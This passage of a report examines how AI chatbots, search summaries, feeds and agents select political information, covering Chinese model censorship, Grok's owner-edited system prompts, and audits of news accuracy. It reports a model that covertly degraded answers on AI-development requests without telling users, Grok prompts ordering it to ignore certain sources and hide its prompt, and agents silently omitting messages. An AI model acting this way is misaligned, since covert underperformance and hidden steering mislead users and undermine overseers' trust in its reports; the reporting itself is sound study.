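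Pan and Xu conclude that these explanations cannot account for the whole difference and that government rules are probably an important factor, though they do not claim to have proved it. ChatGLM, which had the lowest refusal rate of the Chinese models, was the only one released before the rules took effect, which fits their view. But it is a single model with academic origins, and its makers may have had other priorities.

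The rules can affect an AI system at more than one stage. China's internet regulator reported that during a 2025 campaign BaiChuan's developer stopped using questionable data sources, while other companies improved their filters for political content. Someone who sees only the answer cannot tell which of these measures shaped it.

When a model refuses to answer, users can see that something is missing, but Pan and Xu also found answers that looked complete and were not. When asked about internet censorship in China, one model's answer was that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law, with no mention of the system that blocks foreign sites. An official spokesman might use the same kind of selective truth. Another answer described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist, although models also make such errors without any censorship.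 About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models that Pan and Xu scored. The rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was about 8 percent, within the American range.

### Political slant and overcorrection in American models

American developers have no law of this kind to follow, but their models have political leanings too. In 2024 the researcher David Rozado gave 24 chatbots eleven political questionnaires, and most of them scored left of centre. Models tested before post-training did not show this leaning, but they answered so incoherently that the comparison is weak evidence that post-training causes it. Rozado also moved a model to the left or the right with a modest amount of extra training on political text, so a developer could do the same.

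A questionnaire is a crude way to measure a chatbot's political leaning, because few users ask a chatbot to rate its agreement with a slogan. A left-of-centre score also doesn't mean that anyone at the company wanted one. Raters may have preferred polite and inclusive answers, for instance, and the political leaning may have been a side effect.

Google's attempt to correct for bias in Gemini's images went too far. In February 2024, users shared historically inaccurate pictures of people that Gemini had generated, some of them offensive, and Google suspended the feature. The company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because image generators otherwise tend to repeat the stereotypes in their training data. But it had not allowed for requests about particular historical groups, where showing a range was plainly wrong. Google admitted that the tool would sometimes "overcompensate". The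 case fits Adrian Kuenzler's remark that attempts to remove one bias often introduce another.

People noticed the fault quickly because many knew what the historical figures had looked like. A similar overcorrection in a summary of an unfamiliar policy debate would be much harder to spot.

### Instructions from the owner

Post-training takes time and specialist staff, but a system prompt is ordinary text that one employee can edit in minutes. The best-documented examples of such edits concern Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok also answers people publicly on Musk's social network X. Musk promotes the chatbot as "maximally truth-seeking" and often criticises its rivals as "woke".

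In February 2025, users found a line in Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore all sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The instruction removed one kind of evidence before Grok wrote its answer. Grok did not have to say anything false, and a user could have read an accurate summary of the remaining sources without knowing that others existed. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved and that xAI had reversed it once people pointed it out. Babuschkin took this as proof that keeping the prompts open was working. But *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (The Decoder, 2025) adds that the prompt also told Grok never to display the prompt itself, which Babuschkin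 described as a precaution against its appearing in answers by accident.

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk often posts about, in replies to unrelated questions. When the computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photo from a dog show and asked whether it was true, Grok replied about attacks on white farmers. According to Newsday (2025), xAI again blamed an unauthorised change by an employee, who had instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its system prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. Golbeck thought that someone had planted the response and mistakenly made it appear far too often. If she was right, users found out about the instruction only because of that mistake.

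xAI's explanation may be true in both cases, and outsiders have no good way to check it. Even if it is, one employee was able to change what a widely used chatbot said about politics, and the same weakness appeared twice in three months.

Some of Grok's answers later changed without a rogue employee's involvement. When a user asked it to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk was displeased and said he would fix the answer by morning. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that Grok afterwards answered the same question with low fertility rates, one of Musk's own concerns. The question asks for a judgement, so neither answer is simply false, but a user who saw only the second would not know that Grok's owner had objected to the first.

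To measure how far such changes had gone, The New York Times put 41 political questions from a University of Chicago research centre to Grok, using system prompts from different times, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that by 11 July 2025, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. Owners can therefore shift a model's answers with instructions, but not always in the direction they want. Grok has also contradicted Musk on immigration and transgender issues, and has told users that he amplifies disinformation.

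Grok 4, released that July, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions without any instruction to do so. When the programmer Simon Willison asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched X for Musk's posts before answering. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that the official system prompt instructed Grok to look for sources representing all sides. Grok gave a longer answer with a range of sources when asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support.

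xAI's explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), was that Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, knew that xAI had made it, and so searched for what the company or Musk had said. The company added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on independent analysis, and said it was also working on a fix to the model itself. Publishing the system prompt would not have revealed this behaviour, because the cause lay in what the model had learned in training. Users discovered it only because Grok displayed its searches.

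In October 2025, xAI also launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia whose articles Grok writes. Every reader sees the same article, so critics can compare it with Wikipedia's line by line. Grokipedia's articles could end up in other companies' training data, where they would affect answers in the same way as the Chinese newspaper scripts.

### A hidden limit at another company

An example unrelated to party politics is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. It had a safeguard that detected requests about developing advanced language models and deliberately made the answers less effective without telling the user. Anthropic had mentioned this in the system card, the long technical document that accompanies a new model. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that critics called it secret sabotage. According to Willison (2026),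 Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop such refusals altogether.

A company can have good reasons to limit help with dangerous work. But a researcher who gets a poor answer usually assumes that the model isn't good enough, and may drop a promising idea. An open refusal would at least let the researcher look for help elsewhere. Disclosing the policy in a system card let specialists find it and object to it, but did little for ordinary users.

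### Telling steering from accident

Some of these cases are deliberate steering, some are careless design and some are bias inherited from the training data, though people tend to call them all bias. The evidence for steering is strongest when it rests on a written instruction or a stated aim, as with the February prompt, Anthropic's safeguard and Musk's promise of a fix. Google's image generator is better described as careless design, and so are Grok 4's searches for its owner's views, unless evidence emerges that someone wanted them. The favourable answers about governments that control their media appear to come from the training data.

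One case can belong to more than one category. Somebody at xAI wrote the May instruction on purpose, but probably did not intend it to appear in conversations about dogs. Inherited bias can also become a choice. Since Waight and colleagues published their results, developers can no longer say that they do not know how much official text is in their data, so a developer that leaves the problem alone is accepting it.

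Outsiders can narrow down the cause of a slanted answer by changing one thing at a time. The New York Times changed the system prompt, Waight and colleagues changed the language, and the Oversight Board changed the country that a request was about. These tests can show where to look, but not what anyone intended. A company also finds it harder to blame a rogue employee if the same slant appears in successive versions.

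The known cases of steering are probably the clumsy ones, which left evidence, as Montesinos did by filming his own bribes. An owner who wanted to avoid attention would leave the system prompt alone and use post-training to slightly change the emphasis of many answers. Researchers worry about a more extreme version, in which a model is secretly loyal to one person or group. Even a fairly strong bias is hard to detect from a single conversation. The research assistants who preferred the Chinese-prompted answer three times out of four could compare both answers, whereas a user normally sees only one.

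## How AI search and personal assistants choose what people see

When someone asks an AI system about this week's news, the answer depends more on the documents the system finds at that moment than on its training. Some person or program has to choose those documents. Social networks and search engines have made similar choices for years, but they give readers more to compare than an AI answer does.

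### How a feed orders posts

A social media feed can draw on far more posts than anyone will read. For each post, the platform predicts how likely this particular user is to like it, reply to it, share it and so on. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ is the predicted probability of the first reaction, such as a like, and w₁ is the weight the company gives that reaction. Posts with the highest scores appear first. Real systems also filter out some posts and insert advertisements, but this sum mostly determines the order.

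Suppose two posts are about a new housing law. One explains what the law changes, and the other angrily attacks the minister behind it. A like has a weight of 1 and a share a weight of 3.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a share | Score if a reply counts 1 | Score if a reply counts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 10% | 1% | 3% | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Attack | 4% | 5% | 2% | 0.15 | 0.35 |

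Suppose a feed scores an explanation at 0.19 + 0.01w and an attack at 0.10 + 0.05w, where w is the weight given to replies. The explanation ranks first when w is 1 and the attack when w is 5, with the order changing at 2.25. Raising the weight changes which post the user sees first, even though both are still available and the user's tastes have not changed. The company may have raised it only because replies keep people on the site. In the ranking weights that Twitter, now X, published in 2023, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like.

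The user can read both posts by scrolling far enough, and can see who wrote each. But most platforms keep their ranking weights private, and a user does not see the posts that scored too low to appear or how the same posts were ordered for a neighbour.

### From a list of links to one text

A search engine also ranks pages, but it returns them as a list. Although few people look far down it, the list shows headlines about the housing law from several publishers. A reader can open two pages that disagree, or try the same words in another search engine.

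An AI system goes further by keeping only some of the pages it retrieves and merging them into a single text, usually with a few links. Suppose it finds ten pages on the housing law and writes its answer from three. Two of these predict lower rents and the third argues that the evidence is weak. The answer might give the third page a full sentence, shrink it to "some experts are cautious" or leave it out. A reader can check the answer against the linked pages, but has no list of the seven the system dropped.

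Merging sources can also produce a statement that none of them made. *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* ("Five AI chatbots put to an accuracy test"), from the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, describes an example that the British fact-checking charity Full Fact found in August 2026. Google's Gemini chatbot gave 12,210 as the number of migrants who had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year. It had apparently taken the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 who arrived in July. The result therefore still included the arrivals of 1 August. Anyone who clicked through to the sources would probably not have found the figure.

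An AI answer can correct a false assumption in a user's question, which a list of links cannot do. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. One asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot tested and Google's AI summary pointed out the error. Across all the questions, the chatbots debunked the false story about three quarters of the time.

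The chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results, but the summaries at the top of search pages failed more often. NPR counted a search engine as failing only if all the relevant links on its first page offered nothing but false information, while an AI answer failed if it did not challenge the story at all. The standard for search engines was lenient, since a user might open the one bad link on a page of good ones. This makes the chatbots' better result more impressive and may partly explain the summaries' worse one. NPR also found that, for the most part, AI answers cited state-controlled media about as often as search results linked to it.

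### How many people rely on AI answers

About 60 percent of American adults say they read AI summaries in search results, 30 percent say they don't and 10 percent are unsure, according to *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people published in June (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). The share who read them is 72 percent among people under 30 and 38 percent among those 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries*). About half of adults use chatbots and 44 percent use ChatGPT, but only 13 percent say they get news from a chatbot. Many more people therefore see AI answers in ordinary searches than go to a chatbot for news.

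A survey by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found that one in five people in Britain now uses AI to access news, though the BBC still dominates (Ponsford, 2026, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*). Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10 percent across the countries it surveys, up from 7 percent a year earlier. Only 1 percent call AI their main source. The most common use is asking follow-up questions, and a third of these users ask a chatbot how reliable a news source is, relying on it to interpret news as well as to choose what they see.

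### What summaries do to clicks

Readers can check a summary against its sources only if they open them. Browsing data that Pew published in July 2025 suggested that few do. People who saw a summary on Google clicked an ordinary link 8 percent of the time, half the usual rate (Fortune, 2025). But Google does not show summaries for every search, and people might have clicked less on the searches that trigger one anyway.

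Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, removed this problem by assigning people at random. A browser extension recorded the searches of 1,065 American Chrome users for two weeks. For some of them, it also deleted Google's summaries, called AI Overviews, and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Most participants did not notice. Overviews came up on about 42 percent of searches. On those searches, people who saw them clicked an average of 0.38 ordinary links, while people whose Overviews had been removed clicked 0.61. The summaries reduced clicks by 38 percent, a figure that Agarwal and Sen later put at 39.8 percent. Across all searches, outside sites lost roughly one visit for every ten searches.

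Participants were equally satisfied with their searches with or without the summaries. That weakens the argument that people stop clicking because the summary serves them better, although it could also mean that they don't much care how they get an answer. Links inside the summaries drew only about 8 percent of all clicks. The drop in clicks came from summaries at the very top of the page, so changing the layout might restore some of the visits. The experiment covered only desktop computers, and Google limits its summaries on breaking news, so the loss for news sites could differ.

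In a Reuters Institute survey, 4 percent of people said they always or often click through from an AI chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19 percent from search and 17 percent from social media. These are shares of everyone surveyed, and only 9 percent used chatbots for news, so nearly half of those users said they always or often click through. People may exaggerate a habit that reflects well on them, but chatbot users were also more likely than others to say they click to verify something.

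### Which publishers the answers cite

Many readers never get past the answer, so being cited in it matters a good deal to publishers. For *Revealed* (January 2026), the British think tank IPPR put 100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews and examined more than 2,500 links. The BBC, Britain's most widely used and trusted news source, did not appear in any of the answers from ChatGPT or Gemini, but appeared in 36 percent of Perplexity's. Google showed an Overview for 61 of the questions, and 32 of these (52.5 percent) used the BBC as a source.

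The BBC was absent from ChatGPT partly because it had tried to stop AI companies from taking its content without permission, and OpenAI appears to have respected that. According to Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands*, Perplexity kept citing the BBC even though the broadcaster had blocked its crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. The BBC had threatened to sue Perplexity the year before. The gap between Google's two products probably has a similar cause. Publishers could keep their pages out of Gemini through a separate setting, but Overviews drew on the ordinary search index, which few news sites can risk leaving. Regulators have since taken up this problem.

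The Guardian, which has a licensing deal with OpenAI, was a source in 58 percent of ChatGPT's answers, while the Telegraph was in 4 percent and the Daily Mail in none. IPPR treats licensing as one reason for such differences. It can't be the only one, because the Guardian was also the most common source on Gemini, at 53 percent, where the OpenAI deal doesn't apply. The Guardian's website is free to read, which makes it easier for any system to use.

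On average, each tool gave 34 percent of its links to news organisations to a single outlet. Nielsen (2026), in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*, applied a standard measure of market concentration to IPPR's results. The measure adds up the squares of each outlet's share, so one dominant outlet raises it sharply. By this measure, the AI tools concentrated attention more than other ways of finding news. A hundred questions is a small sample, and most people who get news from AI also get it elsewhere. The BBC's reporting may also have reached ChatGPT through other outlets that repeated it. Even so, a British user could not tell from an answer that the country's largest news organisation was missing because of a dispute over permission.

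### Partisan sites that look like local newspapers

Political groups have noticed that AI answers can draw on cheap websites. In September 2026, NewsGuard published an audit of how seven chatbots answered election questions connected with twelve partisan sites that pose as local news outlets. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2 percent of the 168 answers cited at least one such site. Only one answer noted that a site it cited was partisan.

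| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

These percentages are consistent with 24 answers per chatbot, so Copilot and Claude differ by a single answer and the order in the middle of the table means little. NewsGuard built the questions around the sites, so the overall rate doesn't show how often a voter asking an ordinary question would encounter one. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 percent of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9 percent, but the left-leaning networks had published much more during the period, so the difference may reflect the supply of articles more than any bias in the models.

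NewsGuard has a commercial interest in this problem. It charges $4.95 a month for a browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini and, according to the Pew Research Center, is launching a news chatbot limited to sources it rates as reliable. Even so, anyone can easily check that the labels are missing. NewsGuard did not measure whether voters believed the answers.

A month later, NPR reported an independent example in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026). Less than two weeks before the midterm elections, NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates for a House seat in Michigan cared about affordability. ChatGPT's answer began with the claim that the Democrat Sean McCann had the most detailed published plan, and it linked to a site called the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon presented itself as a local news outlet, but all 16 of its stories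 were about McCann. It was one of ten such sites, each promoting one Democrat in a competitive House race. NPR could not find out who ran them, and the House Democrats' campaign committee denied any involvement.

The Beacon could have this effect without printing anything false. McCann may have had the most detailed plan on the web if nobody was writing sixteen articles about his opponents' plans. ChatGPT then turned this imbalance in coverage into a comparison between candidates. A reader who opened the site could have become suspicious after a few headlines, but ChatGPT's answer did not show them. Huo (2026) found in the NPR story that Google's products avoided promoting such sites, so it is possible to keep them out.

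### How faithfully the answers report the news

A system can choose a good source and still misreport it. *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (European Broadcasting Union, 22 October 2025) describes a BBC-led study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Attributions were missing, misleading or wrong in 31 percent, and 20 percent had major inaccuracies. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing.

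Public broadcasters compete with these products and want regulators to act, so they are not neutral judges. But readers can check for themselves the most common fault they found, poor attribution. The answers were somewhat better than those in a smaller BBC study from February 2025. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the union was still quoting the 45 percent figure in July 2026, although the companies had replaced the models by then.

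Newer tests use different questions and standards, so they cannot show whether the 45 percent has risen or fallen. Forum AI, a startup that evaluates models, asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90 percent of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The share with a factual error was nearly 36 percent, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors* relays that the share was nearly 40 percent in a later Forum AI test of eight chatbots. One answer gave election day as the deadline for requesting a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, but the deadline is a week earlier.

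Full Fact's results were milder. It asked five chatbots the same 22 factual questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The answers were usually right but often incomplete or poorly sourced, and they could change from day to day. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, was most concerned that the chatbots gave correct and outdated answers in the same confident tone. Outdated information can do harm even when a chatbot could easily name a better source. States United, an American group that works on elections, examined nearly 1,000 answers to election questions and found that ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4 percent of its answers, and Google's AI in 55.6 percent.

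### Different true points for different people

Adrian Kuenzler and the computer scientist Stefan Schmid use the term "communication bias" for a model's tendency to emphasize some perspectives and downplay others while keeping its facts correct. Most audits look for wrong or badly sourced answers, so they would miss two accurate answers that leave two people with opposite impressions.

In Kuenzler's example, an activist and a business owner ask about the same climate law. Suppose the law will cut emissions by a fifth, miss the country's own target, raise electricity prices by 3 percent and pay for home insulation. An AI assistant with room for two points in each answer could tell the activist about the cut and the missed target, and the business owner about the prices and the insulation. Each answer would leave out half the relevant facts. If the two later argue about the law, each may think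 the other has been misinformed, although neither was told anything false.

Some of this tailoring is good service. A business owner needs to know about costs, and a doctor explains an illness differently to a colleague than to a patient. Part of it is what researchers call sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they seem to want to hear. Kuenzler thinks communication bias has deeper causes, in who builds the systems, which data they use and what the companies gain from refining them one way or another. If so, a model that stopped flattering its users could still consistently favour some perspectives.

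IPPR switched off every personalisation feature before its test. That was sensible for comparing tools, but the results don't show how emphasis might vary between users. To measure that, an auditor would have to ask the same question using many invented user profiles and count how often each relevant point appeared in the answers to each profile. The auditor would first have to list the relevant points, which means deciding what a complete answer contains.

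### Assistants that act before anyone asks

People who use a search engine choose what to ask, but personal agents can take over part of that choice. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send emails and make purchases on their own initiative, through whatever accounts the user has connected. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had just opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Meta has a competing agent, Muse. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, according to the broadcaster CNA.

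A person might let an AI agent read their mail and report what matters. If eighty messages arrive and the agent mentions only four, it may leave out a notice that the council will take comments on a new road until Friday. The agent has said nothing false, and the notice is still in the inbox, but the person doesn't object to the road because they never learn about the plan. Bachrach and Baratz described this kind of power in city politics, where some matters never reached the agenda. In the mail example, the omission can happen without anyone intending it, since the agent may have learned that this user rarely opens mail from the council.

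Human secretaries have always filtered mail too, but one who dislikes the council affects a single employer, while an AI agent's habits can affect millions of people in the same week. An agent's mistakes are also harder to notice than a search engine's, because the user has no question in mind to judge the result against. Similarly, if an agent compares three insurance firms and buys from one, its user may never hear of a fourth.

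In principle, auditors could run a fair test by creating two mailboxes that differ in one respect, such as the user's politics, sending both the same messages and comparing what the agent reports. They would need many such pairs, and the company would have to permit the test or at least tolerate it.

### Advertising

A company that decides what people see can sell some of that visibility. Google has placed ads in and around its AI Overviews since 2024. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the free and cheaper versions of ChatGPT in the United States. The company promised to label the ads, place them below the answer, keep them away from sensitive subjects such as politics, and prevent them from influencing what ChatGPT says. Meta announced in 2025 that it would use what people tell its AI to choose the ads they see elsewhere on its platforms.

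Google has less to lose from its AI Overviews than publishers do. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, these summaries reduced clicks on ordinary links but not on sponsored ones. Google could therefore divert readers from other sites without losing the ad clicks it earns money from, though the experiment does not show that it designed the summaries to do this.

A label lets users discount a paid message, as smokers could have discounted an Old Gold advertisement, but it doesn't show whether money has affected the answer above it, for example by making the system slightly more likely to retrieve an advertiser's pages. OpenAI has promised not to let this happen, but a user who sees one answer cannot verify that. Researchers could test it by asking the same product questions before and after a firm starts advertising and checking whether the firm appears more often. Labels also don't address advertising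 disguised as a source. Whoever was behind the Kalamazoo Beacon had spent their money on articles rather than paid placement, so ChatGPT had no ad to label when it cited the site.

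## How much selected facts change what people believe

ChatGPT's answer to NPR was that Sean McCann had the most detailed published plan on affordability, but NPR did not test whether such answers win votes. Testing this requires giving similar groups different selections of information and then asking them the same questions. Researchers have run such experiments on television news, headlines, social media feeds, AI summaries and chatbots.

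Studies of persuasion often report their results in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's opinions vary. If 100 people were ranked by how strongly they support a policy, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone in the middle up about four places, and a shift of 0.25 would move them up about ten.

### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

In 2020 the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular viewers of Fox News, which leans conservative, to watch its rival CNN. Chen and Yang's experiment with Beijing students had inspired them. They told Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that they used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox and very little CNN. They recruited 763 people who were willing to watch another channel and offered 304 of them, chosen at random, $15 an hour to watch CNN in the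 evenings for four weeks. Participants had to pass quizzes about the programmes to get the money, and answered 12.4 of 15 questions correctly on average. The other 459 received no offer.

Fox News viewers who were paid to watch CNN averaged 5.8 hours of it a week, according to *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022). That September, Fox concentrated on racial protests and CNN on the pandemic. Each channel also neglected facts that hurt its own side or helped the other. Fox said almost nothing about infection rates being much higher in the United States than in other countries. CNN gave less time than Fox to Trump's part in the agreements that Israel reached with the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Broockman and Kalla call this partisan coverage filtering.

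Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports that the CNN viewers were 6 percentage points more likely than the unpaid group to think other countries had controlled the pandemic better. They were 6 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden would end police funding, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. They also considered the subjects Fox stressed much less important, as one would expect from agenda setting. Their rating of Trump fell by 3 points on a "feeling thermometer", which normally runs from 0 to 100.

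Broockman and Kalla found no change in the viewers' party identification or in how they voted that November, and their views on policing, climate change and race stayed largely the same. Their opinion of CNN didn't improve either, so they had learned from a channel they still disliked.

They also became more doubtful, by 0.2 standard deviations, that Fox would discuss something bad Trump had done. In the unravelling argument, an audience can infer bad news from silence only if it knows there is news to report. Watching CNN for a month seems to have given these viewers some examples of news that Fox left out.

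Two months later most of them were watching Fox again, and Lempinen reports that their opinions had returned almost completely to where they started. Kalla was more cautious, telling Yale Alumni Magazine that the later data were inconclusive, though many of the effects appeared to have faded.

Switching viewers from Fox to CNN changed the hosts, tone and opinions as well as the facts, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from selection alone. Viewers seem to have changed their belief about infection rates because they learned a new fact, and their belief about police funding more because they stopped hearing a claim that Fox had kept implying. Everyone in the study had also agreed beforehand that they might watch CNN, and many Fox viewers would refuse to watch it. Broockman and Kalla had the money to test a switch in only one direction, and they chose Fox viewers because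 a Republican was president.

### A true headline about a doctor's death

In early 2021 the Chicago Tribune accurately reported in a headline that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine and that health officials were investigating why. The article acknowledged that nobody yet knew the cause, but most people who see a headline on Facebook never open the article. When millions of people get a vaccine, some will die of unrelated causes within two weeks, but the headline didn't mention this.

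Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated in 2024 how much harm headlines like this did compared with outright falsehoods. They defined a story's impact as its effect on people who see it multiplied by the number who do. To measure the effect, they showed 130 vaccine headlines to survey participants and asked about their intention to get vaccinated. The experiments had 18,725 participants in total (Allen 2025, *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook*). Both true and false headlines lowered that intention if they suggested that the vaccine was bad for people's health.

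The researchers then used crowd ratings and machine learning to predict the effect of all 13,206 widely viewed vaccine links on Facebook in the first three months of 2021, and combined the predictions with Facebook's own view counts. According to CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, sceptical stories that fact-checkers had not flagged reduced vaccination intentions by an estimated 2.28 percentage points per American user. That was about 46 times the effect of stories flagged as false, which reduced intentions by 0.05 points.

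The flagged stories were more persuasive per view, but few people saw them. They had 8.7 million views among about 233 million users, or roughly 0.04 views per user. False claims lowered intentions by 1.5 points in the survey experiments, so that many views would lower them by about 0.06 points per user, close to the published 0.05. The unflagged stories were less persuasive but lowered intentions 46 times as much in total, so they must have had more than 46 times as many views, or over 400 million. The Tribune headline alone had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged stories combined.

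The 2.28-point figure comes from a model, not from direct observation of 233 million people. The model assumes that a headline someone scrolls past on a phone has the same effect as one shown in a survey, and that the effects of separate headlines add up. The figure also concerns intentions, and some people who tell a survey they are less likely to get vaccinated still do. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) mentions an exploratory estimate that as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated without this material, which requires further assumptions.

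Many of the unflagged stories came from reputable newspapers, but some of the others may have been false, because fact-checkers cannot read everything. The comparison best supports a point about moderation, that a platform that removed every flagged story would have prevented very little of the estimated harm. The Tribune's editors probably wanted readers, not fewer vaccinations, so this looks like selective truth that nobody intended to be deceptive.

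### Switching a feed's algorithm on and off

The view counts show how much depends on what reaches people, and on social media a ranking algorithm largely determines that. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of X's algorithm on 4,965 active American users in the summer of 2023. X let users choose between an algorithmic feed, which was the default, and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed, newest first. Before the experiment, 76 percent used the algorithmic feed. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

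This amounted to two experiments, one on users who had to switch the algorithm on and one on users who had to switch it off. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between those who switched and those who stayed.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
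| Did not view Ukraine's president positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right by 0.12 standard deviations across all the questions on policy and current events. Switching it off had no clear effect, even though three times as many people took part in that half of the experiment. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party.

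A browser extension recorded what some participants saw. Conservative posts were about 20 percent more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts about 3 percent more. Posts from news organisations fell from 27 percent of the feed to 11 percent, while posts from political activists rose from 22 percent to 27 percent. The algorithm may have favoured these posts simply because people react to them. Posts in the algorithmic feed had almost five times as many likes, and an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, before Elon Musk bought the company. The posts also included opinions, jokes and no doubt some falsehoods, so the experiment measures the effect of ranking all kinds of posts, not just true statements.

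This result differs from the best-known earlier evidence. During the 2020 election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. The users saw different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. The Meta experiment only switched the algorithm off, and doing that on X had no effect either. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because of whom people follow. Users who tried the algorithmic feed began following conservative activists it had shown them, and those accounts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. By the end of the study, their chronological feeds contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who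 turns the algorithm off after years of use still follows most of the accounts they found through it.

Experiments in which people leave a platform give some support to the idea that the accounts they follow influence their political views, because leaving also removes those accounts. In a 2018 experiment, leaving Facebook for a time reduced political polarisation. In a 2020 experiment, it appeared to lower support for Trump, though the result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

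The platforms also differ. X is more political than Facebook or Instagram, and its owner may want different things from its feed. The timing of the Meta experiment is a weaker explanation. Broockman and Kalla changed some opinions that same autumn, even though opinions might be expected to be fixed in the last months of a presidential campaign.

Nobody randomly assigned users their original feed, so those who had chosen the chronological one may be more open to new accounts or differ in some other way. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits did not change the results, but researchers cannot adjust for traits they haven't measured. A cleaner test would assign new users a feed at random on the day they join. The shift came from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved, so an algorithm that favoured liberal posts might well have different effects.

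### AI summaries above search results

A feed influences people through hundreds of posts, whereas an AI summary puts its selection of facts into one paragraph. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such a summary in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. They showed 2,004 people mock search results about disputed health issues. Some pages had no summary, while others had one at the top or in the middle that stressed either the benefits or the harms. The researchers registered their main predictions beforehand, which made it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

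Attitudes moved towards whichever summary people saw, by 0.25 standard deviations when it stressed benefits and 0.27 when it stressed harms. Two groups that started with the same views would therefore end up about half a standard deviation apart if they saw opposite summaries.

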